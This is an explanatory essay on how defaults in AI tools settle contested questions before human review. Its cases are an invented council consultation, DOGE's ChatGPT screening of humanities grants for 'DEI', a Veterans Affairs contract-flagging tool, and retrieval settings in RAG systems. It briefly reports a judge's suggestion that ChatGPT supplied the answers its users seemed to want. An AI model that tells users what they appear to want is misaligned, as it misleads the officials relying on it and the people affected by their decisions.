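# How defaults in AI tools settle contested questions before people review them

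## Where an AI tool makes choices before anyone reviews them

Public bodies, courts and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to search, sort and condense written material before a person makes a decision. A planning officer may use one to group letters from residents, a recruiter to rank applications, and a lawyer to find passages in a case file. The reviewer is the person who reads the tool's output and approves, changes or rejects it. By the time the reviewer starts reading, the tool has dropped some material and ordered the rest. Upstream choices are the decisions built into the tool that determine what it drops and how it orders what remains. Many are defaults, which are settings or behaviours that apply when nobody chooses otherwise. A default may come from the vendor, from whoever wrote the instructions, or from how a company trained the underlying model.

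Organizations can adopt such tools with little discussion. Lewisham council in London gave its staff Microsoft's assistant Copilot and ran several other AI projects without a published AI policy or scrutiny from councillors, Stein reported in *Hi, how can I help?* (2026).

### A road scheme and 5,000 comments

In an invented example, a city council wants to replace the parking on one side of a main road with a bus lane. It asks the public for views and receives 5,000 comments: 3,900 through a web form, 700 by email and 400 on paper. A councillor who will vote on the scheme reads one page about the comments, which an AI tool wrote and an officer checked for mistakes.

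The core of the tool is a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it receives. This lets it answer questions, attach labels or write summaries. The prompt is the written instructions that someone gives the model, and a system prompt is the part that applies to every request. Here the officer types, "Summarise residents' main concerns about the design of the bus lane." This prompt covers how to build the lane but not whether to build it. A resident who wrote "please don't do this" has expressed no concern about design, so the model either skips the comment or files it under some detail of the layout.

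The officer then chooses which documents to upload. She or he includes the web-form comments, because they are already in a spreadsheet, and leaves the emails and letters in another folder. The vendor has set the tool to remove duplicates, so it keeps only one copy of a standard text that 601 people pasted into the web form as part of a campaign against the scheme. That leaves 3,300 comments.

The model now does the theme coding, which means sorting free-text responses by topic so that someone can count and compare them. It also chooses the topics. A comment from a shopkeeper who expects to lose customers goes under "parking" because it mentions parking, and "local trade" never becomes a topic. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a paper on AI labelling of public comments, reports that the labels also vary with the choice of model and the phrasing of the prompt, much as they would with a change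 of human labeller.

The tool next applies a filter, a step that removes or demotes items, usually by comparing a score with a cut-off. This one drops any topic raised by fewer than 5% of the comments, which is 165 of the 3,300. Only 140 comments concern access for disabled people, so the tool drops that topic. Another 130 comments on the topic are in the emails and letters, which the officer did not upload. If the officer had uploaded everything, 4,400 comments would have remained after duplicates were removed. Of those, 270, or 6.1%, would have concerned access for disabled people, enough to keep the topic. Both the cut-off and the partial upload were needed to remove it, though each looked harmless.

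For each surviving topic, the tool runs a retrieval step that selects the thirty comments whose wording is closest to the topic's name, and the model reads these before it answers. A long account of a near miss at a crossing may rank too low for the model to read if it doesn't contain the word "safety".

Last, the model writes the summary. The template allows 400 words, so most topics get a sentence or two that mentions a concern without the reasons for it ("some residents raised parking"). The template also lists topics by number of comments, so a mild annoyance that many people share appears above a serious harm to a few. The councillor reads the page between two meetings and mainly remembers the top of it.

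The officer checks the page and finds no errors, since every figure matches the spreadsheet. Everything on the page is true, but the page leaves out something the decision depends on.

Suppose *x* is the full record (here, all 5,000 comments) and *T* is the tool with all its settings, including the prompt, the upload and the cut-off. The reviewer decides on the page the tool produces, *T*(*x*), rather than on *x*, so if two different records would produce the same page, the reviewer cannot tell from the page which one it came from. Changing one setting gives a slightly different tool, *T*′, and a different page, *T*′(*x*), which sometimes changes the decision. The flip rate is the share of final decisions that change when one upstream choice is replaced by another defensible one. The councillor's position is also a small example of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the problem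 of how people can supervise AI work that they cannot fully check themselves.

### True statements that take a side

Suppose the page had stated that the bus lane removes 150 parking spaces when the plan shows 15. Anyone who opens the plan can see the error, and supporters and opponents of the scheme would correct it in the same way.

The 5% cut-off is different, because no document shows that 5% is right and 3% is wrong. Someone who thinks a consultation should reveal what most people want will accept a high cut-off, while someone who thinks it should uncover unexpected harms will want a low one or none. A choice is value-laden when it rests on a judgment about what is good, fair or important, on which reasonable people differ. Many upstream choices, such as the date format or the removal of blank forms, are not value-laden in any interesting sense. The label doesn't depend on motives, so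 duplicate removal can be value-laden even if the vendor added it to save computing time.

The same invented comments show how a choice can be accurate and still take a side. Assume that every comment is either for or against the lane, and that the tool may count them in any of these ways:

| What the tool counts | For | Against | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct comments from the web form | 1,750 | 1,550 | 53% in favour |
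| Distinct comments from all channels | 2,050 | 2,350 | 53% against |
| Every comment received | 2,050 | 2,950 | 59% against |

Each headline is accurate for what it counts, and each can reasonably be defended. Counting every comment treats the 601 campaign supporters as 601 people who took the trouble to write. Counting only distinct comments makes sense if a consultation is meant to collect arguments, since repeating an argument adds nothing. Counting only web form responses is the hardest to defend, though an officer could point out that the form asked everyone the same questions. A councillor who sees only "53% in favour" has no reason to suspect that the figure depends on a disputed view of what consultation is for.

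In 2023 the British government asked for views on restricting disposable vapes and received 118,756 responses. According to press reports quoted in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), the health department used bot-detection methods to identify 76% of them as fraudulent, and 79.6% of the valid remainder supported the plans. Almost all the excluded responses opposed them, so support would have been roughly a fifth if the department had counted everything. Hardly anyone would argue for counting bots, so an early choice can reverse a result and still be correct. Whether a response came from a bot is a matter of fact, but how sure an official should be before discarding it is partly a value judgment, because a test strict enough to catch more bots also excludes more real people.

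The philosopher Ricky Mouser describes a similar pattern among AI researchers in *Valuation Pipelines in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025). Researchers who want a "fair" system need a number to optimise, and several families of fairness metrics compete, each counting some things and ignoring others. Mouser argues that most researchers take whichever metric is already popular. That choice settles moral trade-offs long before ethicists or regulators get involved, and people then mistake agreement on the metric for agreement about fairness itself. They could come to mistake acceptance of the 5% cut-off for agreement about consultation in much the same way.

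### Keeping matters off the agenda

Political scientists faced a version of this problem well before computers sorted letters. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) studied power in an American city by looking at who got their way in important decisions. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied that this method captures only one face of power. People or institutions exercise the other face earlier, by limiting which questions come up for decision. An observer who watches only the vote will miss this, because by then only the safe questions are left. Stone (2006) later described the article's position as a third way between those who thought local elites ran everything and those who saw power as widely spread.

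In the bus-lane case, the prompt narrows the question before the councillor votes. The councillor still votes freely, but the page discusses the lane's design and no longer includes the objection in principle to having one.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the notion of a "nondecision" conflates covert control by someone who wants an issue buried with the general bias of an institution's rules and habits, which nobody need have arranged. Debnam also thought that ordinary study of decisions could do everything the new concept promised. The first objection also applies to AI tools. A vendor's duplicate remover is an example of general bias, while an officer who words a prompt to hide opposition is exercising covert control, and the two call for different remedies even if the resulting page is identical. The second objection is easier to answer for software than for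 a town hall, because a setting in *T* is usually a line of text or a number, so an investigator with access can change it and run the same comments again.

### How strongly defaults hold people

Agenda power explains how a default can shape a vote, but not why the default stays in place when the officer could change it. Writers on the subject usually turn to research on organ donation to explain this.

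*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts a 2003 online experiment in which the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When being a donor was the default, 82% agreed. When people had to choose with no default, 79% agreed, and when the default was not to donate, only 42% did. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries, and found that consent averaged 98% in seven that presumed it unless a person opted out and about 15% in four that required people to opt in, according to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024).

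A later meta-analysis, *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), supports the general finding but makes it look less dependable. It combined the results of 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. Forty-six of the datasets showed a significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a negative one. A check for unpublished studies suggested that, if anything, larger effects were missing from the literature, though the researchers advised caution because results varied so much between studies. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs, and a vendor's factory setting can easily look like both.

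The evidence from organ donation has weakened. Registered consent does not always lead to a transplant, because families may object and hospitals need surgeons and coordinators. A 2019 review, *Does changing defaults save lives?*, was fairly favourable to presumed consent but treated it as one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues followed five countries that had switched to opt-out and found no increase in deceased donors on average. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched with eighteen that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and living donors fell by 29%, apparently because people believed the shortage had been solved.

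So a default can greatly change what people put on a form while barely changing the outcome the form was for. The councillor might likewise vote the same way after reading any of the three headlines, which could only be tested by comparing final decisions.

People in the donation experiment could also see the preset answer and change it with a click, whereas the councillor sees only a finished page. If the research applies to the bus lane at all, it applies to the officer who left the vendor's settings alone, and even that means extrapolating from people choosing for themselves to an official configuring software at work.

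### Staff select too

The council may still have been right to use the tool. At 100 words each, 5,000 comments run to half a million words. Reading them would take most of a working week without interruption, and few councillors would do it, so somebody has to shorten the record. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), Beth Simone Noveck accepts that governments face more public input than any person could absorb, but insists that each compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears.

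Officers who do the work by hand make the same kinds of choices, sometimes badly. In 2025 the High Court in London ruled on a traffic scheme for which council staff had consulted residents and reported the results without an AI tool. The deputy judge, Smith (2025), in *West Dulwich Action Group v LB Lambeth*, noted a question asking on which days parking controls should operate if the council introduced them. Respondents had no way to answer that there should be none. Although 67.5% of respondents said they were unhappy or very unhappy with the proposals, an appendix to a later officers' report referred to "a minority" who did not support some part of the scheme. The council's barrister argued that its summary of one hostile public meeting contained nothing inaccurate and that its reports had not concealed the satisfaction figures. The council still lost, because the judge held that the consultation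 process was lawful but the council's handling of what people had told it was not, as The Independent reported. The council had wrongly failed to consider a 53-page dossier from residents, according to BBC's *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful*.

The right comparison for *T*(*x*) is therefore the page that officers would have written in the time available, and the tool may well do better on some points. It does not tire by comment 3,000, and it has no stake in the scheme. Its weakness is that one vendor's default repeats in every council that buys the product, whereas officers differ, so their leanings partly cancel out across many consultations. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark of AI feedback on proposed US regulations, gives some idea of how strong a shared leaning can be. It found that 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims.

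## Prompts that fix what a contested term means

In the bus-lane example, the officer's prompt narrowed the question to the lane's design. A prompt can also settle what a disputed word means, by using the word and leaving the model to interpret it. In March 2025 a US official did this with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) while choosing which humanities grants to cancel. Scholars and their associations sued, and the lawsuit made the prompt and the model's answers public.

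### The grant prompt

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, exhibitions and teaching. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) grants and programmes as far as the law allowed. NEH staff responded by rating the grants awarded since January 2021 as "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A", by how closely each seemed to relate to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit charged with cutting spending, then took over the review.

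In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), McMahon, the federal judge in the case, used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh did. Neither had ever worked in government or assessed a humanities project. Before they first met the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and listed grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". Once he had the staff ratings, he went back to the grants marked N/A, which staff had in effect cleared, to look for more that he could put "on the road to termination".

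Fox submitted each short description from the agency's spreadsheet to ChatGPT with the same prompt. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to respond "factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes" or "No" and adding a brief explanation. He copied the explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined the results with the staff ratings, and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair.

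That prompt is only a few lines long, but it settles several things on which people disagree.

Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. Some people use "DEI" to mean hiring policies and staff training, others use it for the view that society should not exclude disadvantaged groups, and others use it for almost any work about a minority. A history of a Black newspaper is DEI in the last sense but not in the first. If the prompt doesn't say which meaning to use, the answer depends on associations the model picked up in training, and the model may not apply the same meaning from one grant to the next.

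"At all" then makes the threshold for a "Yes" about as low as it can be. Most humanities projects have some connection with culture, identity or the history of a people, and McMahon noted that descriptions with general references of this kind frequently came back as "Yes". Staff had used a graded scale, so a faint connection could be rated "low". The prompt allowed only two answers, with no option for "partly" or "the description doesn't say", so a project with one sentence about welcoming all visitors fell into the same category as a project wholly about diversity.

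A limit of 120 characters leaves room for about twenty words, which is enough to name a link between a project and DEI but hardly enough to weigh that link against everything else the project does. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so if it is told to begin with "Yes" or "No", it gives the verdict before the explanation, and the explanation then has to fit the verdict. This is less of a problem with some newer models, which work through a question before they answer. The opinion refers only to ChatGPT and doesn't specify which model Fox used.

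Finally, Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not read the applications, the reviewers' assessments or the projects' websites. He thought the spreadsheet gave "a thorough description". A summary of a few sentences rarely explains a project's methods, and applicants probably wrote theirs to please the funder. Congress had told NEH to support work reflecting the "diversity and richness" of American culture and to pay particular regard to under-represented scholars and institutions. An applicant in 2022 therefore had good reason to include a word like "inclusive", even though it could get the grant cancelled three years later.

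### Plastics and the lost books of Moses

One grant funded a study, *How the City Became Plastic*. According to its description, people from the plastics industry persuaded or pressured American cities between 1950 and 1980 to rewrite their building codes and waste rules in favour of plastic products. The evidence came from New York, Los Angeles, Cleveland and Pittsburgh. ChatGPT answered "Yes", with a rationale that restated the description, mentioned the influence on waste management and infrastructure codes, and ended with the tag "#DEI".

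Like the 150 lost parking spaces in the bus-lane example, this is a plain mistake and not a disputed judgment, because no reading of DEI makes sense of it. The rationale contains no link to any group of people, and the tag only asserts the conclusion. The rationale is also about 175 characters long, which is over the limit. Anyone who checked it against the question could have seen that it gave no answer.

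The other grant was to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses that are not part of the Hebrew Bible, such as the *Book of Jubilees* and the *Testament of Moses*. They survive in damaged fragments, and the researchers planned to read them with multispectral imaging, which photographs a page under different wavelengths of light to bring out faded ink. According to the description, the texts would give insight into Jewish thought of two thousand years ago. ChatGPT picked out the phrase "Jewish thought" and answered "Yes".

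McMahon treats this as another absurd result. It is absurd as a description of the project, but harder to dismiss as an answer to Fox's question, which was whether the project related *at all* to DEI. The project concerns Jewish writing, and Jews are a religious and ethnic minority in the United States, so someone who takes DEI to cover any work on a minority could defend the "Yes". Correcting that answer means deciding what DEI covers and how strong the connection must be. The prompt left the meaning of DEI to the model, and the words "at all" made almost any connection enough.

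Similar answers appear throughout the opinion. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for an edition of all surviving inscribed Roman laws, for repairing a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts, on the ground that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion. McMahon suggests that the model may have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. Language models do sometimes favour the answer a user seems to want, but nobody tested whether that happened here. An undefined term and the low threshold of "at all" could have produced most of the same answers anyway, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No".

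### The acting chair's objections

McDonald received the rationales without knowing that ChatGPT had written them, and later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. His spreadsheet had a column of answers but did not include the question they answered. "Yes" in a column about DEI looks like a finding that a grant promotes DEI, but the question had been whether the grant had any connection to DEI.

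McDonald still objected. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that where the rationale itself made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it, and added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination notices and sent them under McDonald's name.

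When lawyers later showed McDonald individual rationales, he disagreed with several. One project was to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps so that readers could still work the flaps on a screen. ChatGPT had described this as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant. He also rejected the label for a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California, but that disagreement was about what the label meant, since the newspapers clearly concern a minority.

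The prompt almost went undisclosed. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or generative AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. The spreadsheet of staff ratings and the one with DOGE's DEI review have been public since March 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs.

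### What the court held

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial, because the material facts were not in dispute. She held that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, since Congress had given that power to NEH's chair. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by cancelling grants because of the views it thought they expressed or because the Biden administration had awarded them. Sorting projects by race, ethnicity, religion, sex and similar characteristics, she found, violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

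Two grants for veterans illustrate the last point. One would have paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences from the Second World War to Afghanistan, and ChatGPT labelled it DEI because the project aimed to recognise their contributions. The other would have brought veterans, serving soldiers and other people in West Texas together to read literature about war. ChatGPT labelled this one "No" for DEI because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon saw no basis for treating the grants differently other than the veterans' ethnicity.

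The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from ending the same grants on the same or similar grounds, though she did not order immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. ACLS told grantees that the government still had to comply with the ruling during the appeal.

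McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh, not ChatGPT, made the decisions to cancel a thousand grants. Fox said that he used ChatGPT "to pull out anything related to DEI", and under oath he defended some of the ChatGPT answers that troubled McMahon most. He agreed, for example, that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, was DEI because it focused on "a singular race". On grants like that one, he and the model interpreted the term the same way.

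The counts also make it hard to say how much the prompt affected the outcome. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It marked 1,057 as DEI, so it cancelled roughly 400 without that label. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a "Yes" was enough to end a grant. A grant marked "No" was still likely to be cancelled. A better prompt would have changed many labels but might have changed few final decisions, which are what the flip rate counts. The opinion also doesn't report how many grants moved from the staff's "N/A" to ChatGPT's "Yes".

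The court also did not rule that a vague prompt is unlawful. McMahon left undecided the plaintiffs' separate claim that the cancellations were arbitrary under the general statute on agency decisions. Her First Amendment ruling depended on officials' attempt to single out disfavoured ideas, not on whether the labels were right. Cancellations based on a carefully defined prompt that found every DEI project and nothing else would have failed on the same ground.

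### "Direct patient care" at Veterans Affairs

The same month, another DOGE employee, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a prompt for the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the department had 76,000 by its own count. Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started on 17 March 2025 and wrote the first version of an AI tool the next day. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation that obtained the code, the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning that the department could supposedly do without them.

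The program gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract document, or roughly 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's number and value on a first pass, then used the same excerpt on a second pass to classify the contract as munchable or not. The limit puzzled experts who examined the prompts for ProPublica, since OpenAI had models that accepted more than fifty times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract.

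The prompt's central instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025) describes how it ranked contracts by their distance from the patient. Bedside nursing was at level 0 and safe, and consultants whose work the department could not take over were at level 1. Services "multiple layers removed from veterans care" were candidates for cutting, as were DEI programmes.

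This ranking assumes one contested meaning of supporting care. A service could be said to support care if someone delivers it to a patient, or if care would stop or become dangerous without it. A hospital's internet connection supports care only in the second sense. The model flagged contracts for internet service, and in one case the stated reason was that the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", which was a fair answer given the prompt.

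The ceiling-lift contract was flagged for a different reason. It covered maintenance at several medical centres of the hoists that staff use to move patients who cannot move themselves, and it described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model had extracted nothing useful from the contract, and every field in its record read "not found". It still flagged the contract, on the grounds that without evidence of essential medical procedures or direct clinical support the contract met the criteria. A cautious official with a blank form would have looked for the document. The model treated missing information as a reason to cut, and this default affects more decisions the less of each contract the model receives. ProPublica reported that the tool had flagged this contract, but did not report that the department had cancelled it.

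The tool also made plain factual errors. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said department staff later corrected such figures, which is plausible because the right amounts were available in public databases. Staff could not look up which contracts support patient care, because no database lists this.

The prompt also targeted DEI, again without defining it, but the model flagged very few contracts on that ground. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the opening pages of a contract would be unlikely to contain such information. At NEH, the same undefined term swept in hundreds of grants. The harm a vague term does therefore depends partly on whether the text the model reads contains anything the term could apply to.

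### Revising a prompt in one direction

Lavingia changed the prompt as he went along. He told ProPublica that one block of extra instructions probably dated from a session in which he ran an earlier version and a DOGE colleague said something like "It's not being aggressive enough." ProPublica found that the only clarifications prompted by past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts, rather than too many.

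Each added rule can look sensible by itself. If the model misses a wasteful consultancy contract, a team may naturally add a line to the prompt describing contracts of that sort. But the new line also applies to similar contracts that are not wasteful, and a team that examines only the misses never sees them.

In a hypothetical department with 1,000 contracts, everyone agrees that 100 are dispensable. The first version of a prompt flags 80 contracts, 60 of them correctly. Each revision then flags 10 more dispensable contracts and 30 more that the department needs.

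| Version | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| After one revision | 120 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| After two | 160 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After three | 200 | 90 | 110 | 10 | 120 |

The total number of mistakes has doubled, and most of the contracts now on the list don't belong there, but someone who checks only the missed contracts sees misses fall from 40 to 10 and concludes that the prompt is improving. Starting with a better prompt would not solve this, because any prompt misses something, and a team that looks only for misses will always find a reason to add another rule. The drift stops when someone also checks a sample of the flagged contracts for ones that should not be there.

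Fox's review at NEH followed the same pattern, although he used one standard prompt throughout. He sent the grants that staff had rated N/A back for another look, but the opinion describes no similar review of grants that staff might have rated too high. A second check limited to cleared cases can only add to the list of flagged ones.

A screening tool can reasonably err on the side of flagging if missing a wasteful contract costs more than an hour of an official's time, provided an official actually spends that hour on review. Lavingia defends his work in roughly this way. He accepts that the code made mistakes, blames a lack of time and proper tools, and says that no contract ended "without human review". "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He also published a version of the code in late March so contractors could see how the tool might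 have classified their contracts.

The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said cancellations followed several reviews by employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. He also said the department would not end contracts for services to veterans, or for work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether those reviews caught the wrongly flagged contracts. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that the department had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This does not prove the tool caused the cancellations, since officials might have chosen the same contracts anyway. Many people inside the department said they could not see who made the final decisions. Staff also described having only hours to defend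 a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, but both concern the period before Lavingia's tool existed.

Some of the added rules look doubtful even before any review. The prompt listed tasks that the department could supposedly bring in-house easily, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts for that reason. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that services like these are cheaper to buy from outside and that the tool should not have flagged them. Lavingia conceded that outside firms might do some of the work better, and that a hiring freeze kept the department from hiring staff to replace them.

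### Two other ways to ask about the grants

Fox could have written the grant prompt differently without making it much longer. The two versions below are invented. Each replaces "at all" with a test of the project's main purpose or subject, and adds a third possible answer and a request for evidence from the text.

The narrower version reads: "DEI means policies or training meant to recruit, retain or include people from under-represented groups. Is carrying out or promoting such policies the main purpose of this project? Answer yes, no or cannot tell, and quote the words you rely on." This is close to a dictionary definition McMahon cites and to the part of the president's order about grantees who had received money to provide or advance DEI.

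The broader version reads: "DEI includes work that documents the exclusion of historically disadvantaged groups or recovers their neglected contributions. Is this the main subject of the project? Answer yes, no or cannot tell, and quote the words you rely on." This definition reflects a federal appeals court's statement, which McMahon also quotes, that DEI conveys the view that excluding such groups is undesirable.

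Both are defensible as readings of the term, though neither would have made the cancellations lawful. Someone applying them by hand to the descriptions in the opinion would probably get these results:

| Grant | ChatGPT's answer | Narrower version | Broader version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How the City Became Plastic* | Yes | No | No |
| Lost writings attributed to Moses | Yes | No | Probably no |
| Boston Pops broadcasts | Yes | No | No |
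| Whaling museum pavilion | Yes | No | No |
| Colfax Massacre documentary | Yes | No | Yes |
| African-American newspapers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese American veterans | Yes | No | Yes |
| War literature in West Texas | No | No | No |

The first four grants lose the label under either definition, though the Moses project is arguable under the broader one. The next three count as DEI only under the broader definition. An official who chose the narrower definition would therefore report that none of these eight projects is DEI, while one who chose the broader definition would report that three are. Both could honestly say that they had applied a clear definition consistently.

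How much a prompt requires for a "Yes" matters separately from how it defines the term. The whaling museum wanted to design an "inclusive" visitor experience in a pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. Restoring "at all" to the narrower version might be enough to get a "Yes" again.

These eight grants can't be used to estimate a flip rate, because McMahon chose several of them to show how strange the results were. Anyone could use the released spreadsheets to try both versions on the full set of descriptions. They would soon find cases that the new wording doesn't settle either. For example, one of the grants that ChatGPT labelled DEI supported a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Under the broader version, the answer depends on whether a "historically disadvantaged group" can live outside the United States.

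## Which sources a retrieval system selects

Fox gave ChatGPT one short grant description at a time, and Lavingia's program submitted the first 10,000 characters of each contract. Tools that answer questions using thousands of court rulings, company filings or asylum policies can't work this way, because processing the whole collection for every question would take too long or cost too much. They rely on retrieval, as the bus-lane tool did when it picked thirty comments for each topic. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, combines retrieval with a language model.

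Wording a question carefully does not control which passages a RAG tool selects. Two officers can type the same question into two tools and get opposite answers, each with accurate citations, because the tools selected different passages.

### From the collection to the answer

Suppose the council in the bus-lane example buys such a tool, and an officer asks it, "Does the council have to assess the effect on shops before it removes parking?" Suppose also that a traders' association has argued in a published briefing that the council does, and that a court has ruled in a similar dispute that it does not.

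Someone has to decide what goes into the collection before the tool can search it. If the council includes only official documents, the tool can find the ruling but not the briefing. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a collection's make-up affects the answers in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They asked small open models to choose between a man and a woman, for example to name a philosopher whose work had impact, with Plato and Susanne Langer as the options. The collection held Wikipedia biographies, about three-quarters of which described men. Llama 3.1 8B chose the man 54% of the time without the biographies and 90% of the time when it read the top-ranked one. For political questions, the collection held equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, and retrieval brought the same model closer to balance, reducing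 its liberal answers from 86% to 65%.

The tool then cuts each document into passages. A cut can separate a court's general rule from the exception in the next paragraph, and it also affects how much a document counts. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open models the same 160 words either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Whoever sets the passage length therefore also influences, usually without meaning to, how much more a long report counts than a short ruling.

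To find relevant passages, the tool converts the question and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A separate model has learned to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A common score for a passage *p* and a question *q* is their cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. A briefing that repeats the officer's question in its first line will score high. A ruling that the authority "discharged its duty by having regard to the representations" may score lower, even though it decides the matter.

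The formula does not account for who wrote a passage, so the court's ruling gets no advantage over the trade body's opinion. That suits an officer who wants to know what people are arguing, but not one who needs to know the law. Designers can add a weight for the source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that such a weight reduced the retrieval of low-credibility material from a collection of 120 health documents. Someone then has to decide which publishers deserve trust. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge this, defines a source's authority as how much a reader should trust it by default when relevance is equal. A single score per publisher will not fit every question, since a court has authority on the council's duties but may know less than the traders about what shops earn.

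The next setting is the number of passages to keep, usually written *k*. Suppose the officer's question produces this ranking:

| Rank | Passage | Similarity | Must the council assess the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traders' association briefing, page 1 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2 | Traders' association briefing, page 4 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 3 | Newspaper column by the association's chair | 0.81 | Yes |
| 4 | Court ruling | 0.79 | No |
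| 5 | Council solicitor's note | 0.77 | No |
| 6 | Letter from a bus users' group | 0.74 | No |

If the tool keeps six passages, the model receives passages from both sides. If it keeps three, the model receives only passages that support "yes" and will probably answer yes, with three citations. A difference of 0.02 in similarity is enough to exclude the court ruling. The vendor may have chosen three for reasons unrelated to shops or parking, such as shorter inputs costing less and containing less irrelevant text.

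Many tools also reorder the passages or drop repetitive ones. All three "yes" passages above come from one organisation. If the tool kept only one passage from each organisation, the top three would be the briefing, the ruling and the solicitor's note, and the majority would switch to "no" with *k* still at three.

Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, give a real example of such crowding. One test question needed two articles, on the 1925 Birthday Honours and on King George V. Plain similarity search filled all five places with birthday honours lists from different years and missed the king. Plain similarity is nevertheless the default in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building these systems. Both offer a switch for a more varied selection, called maximal marginal relevance, but no guidance on when to use it. It picks passages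 one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

λ sim(*p*, *q*) − (1 − λ) max sim(*p*, *s*)

where *s* ranges over the passages already picked. At λ = 1 this is plain similarity, and lower values penalise a passage for resembling an earlier pick. With λ at 0.5, the method missed George V too, and picked Edward VII and a man called George Champagne. Brouillette and colleagues found that forcing variety made results worse when a collection had few near-duplicates. It helped when there were many and the question needed several pieces of evidence.

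The order in which the model reads the passages matters as well. Zhao and colleagues found that they could approximate the overall lean of a model's answers, *R*, with a simple sum:

*R* ≈ *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ + *L*

Here *E*₁ is the average lean of the documents in first position, *w*₁ is how strongly the model responds to that position, and *L* is the model's own lean. On political questions, Llama and Gemma responded most to the first documents, while Qwen responded more evenly across positions. Reordering the same documents can therefore change an answer.

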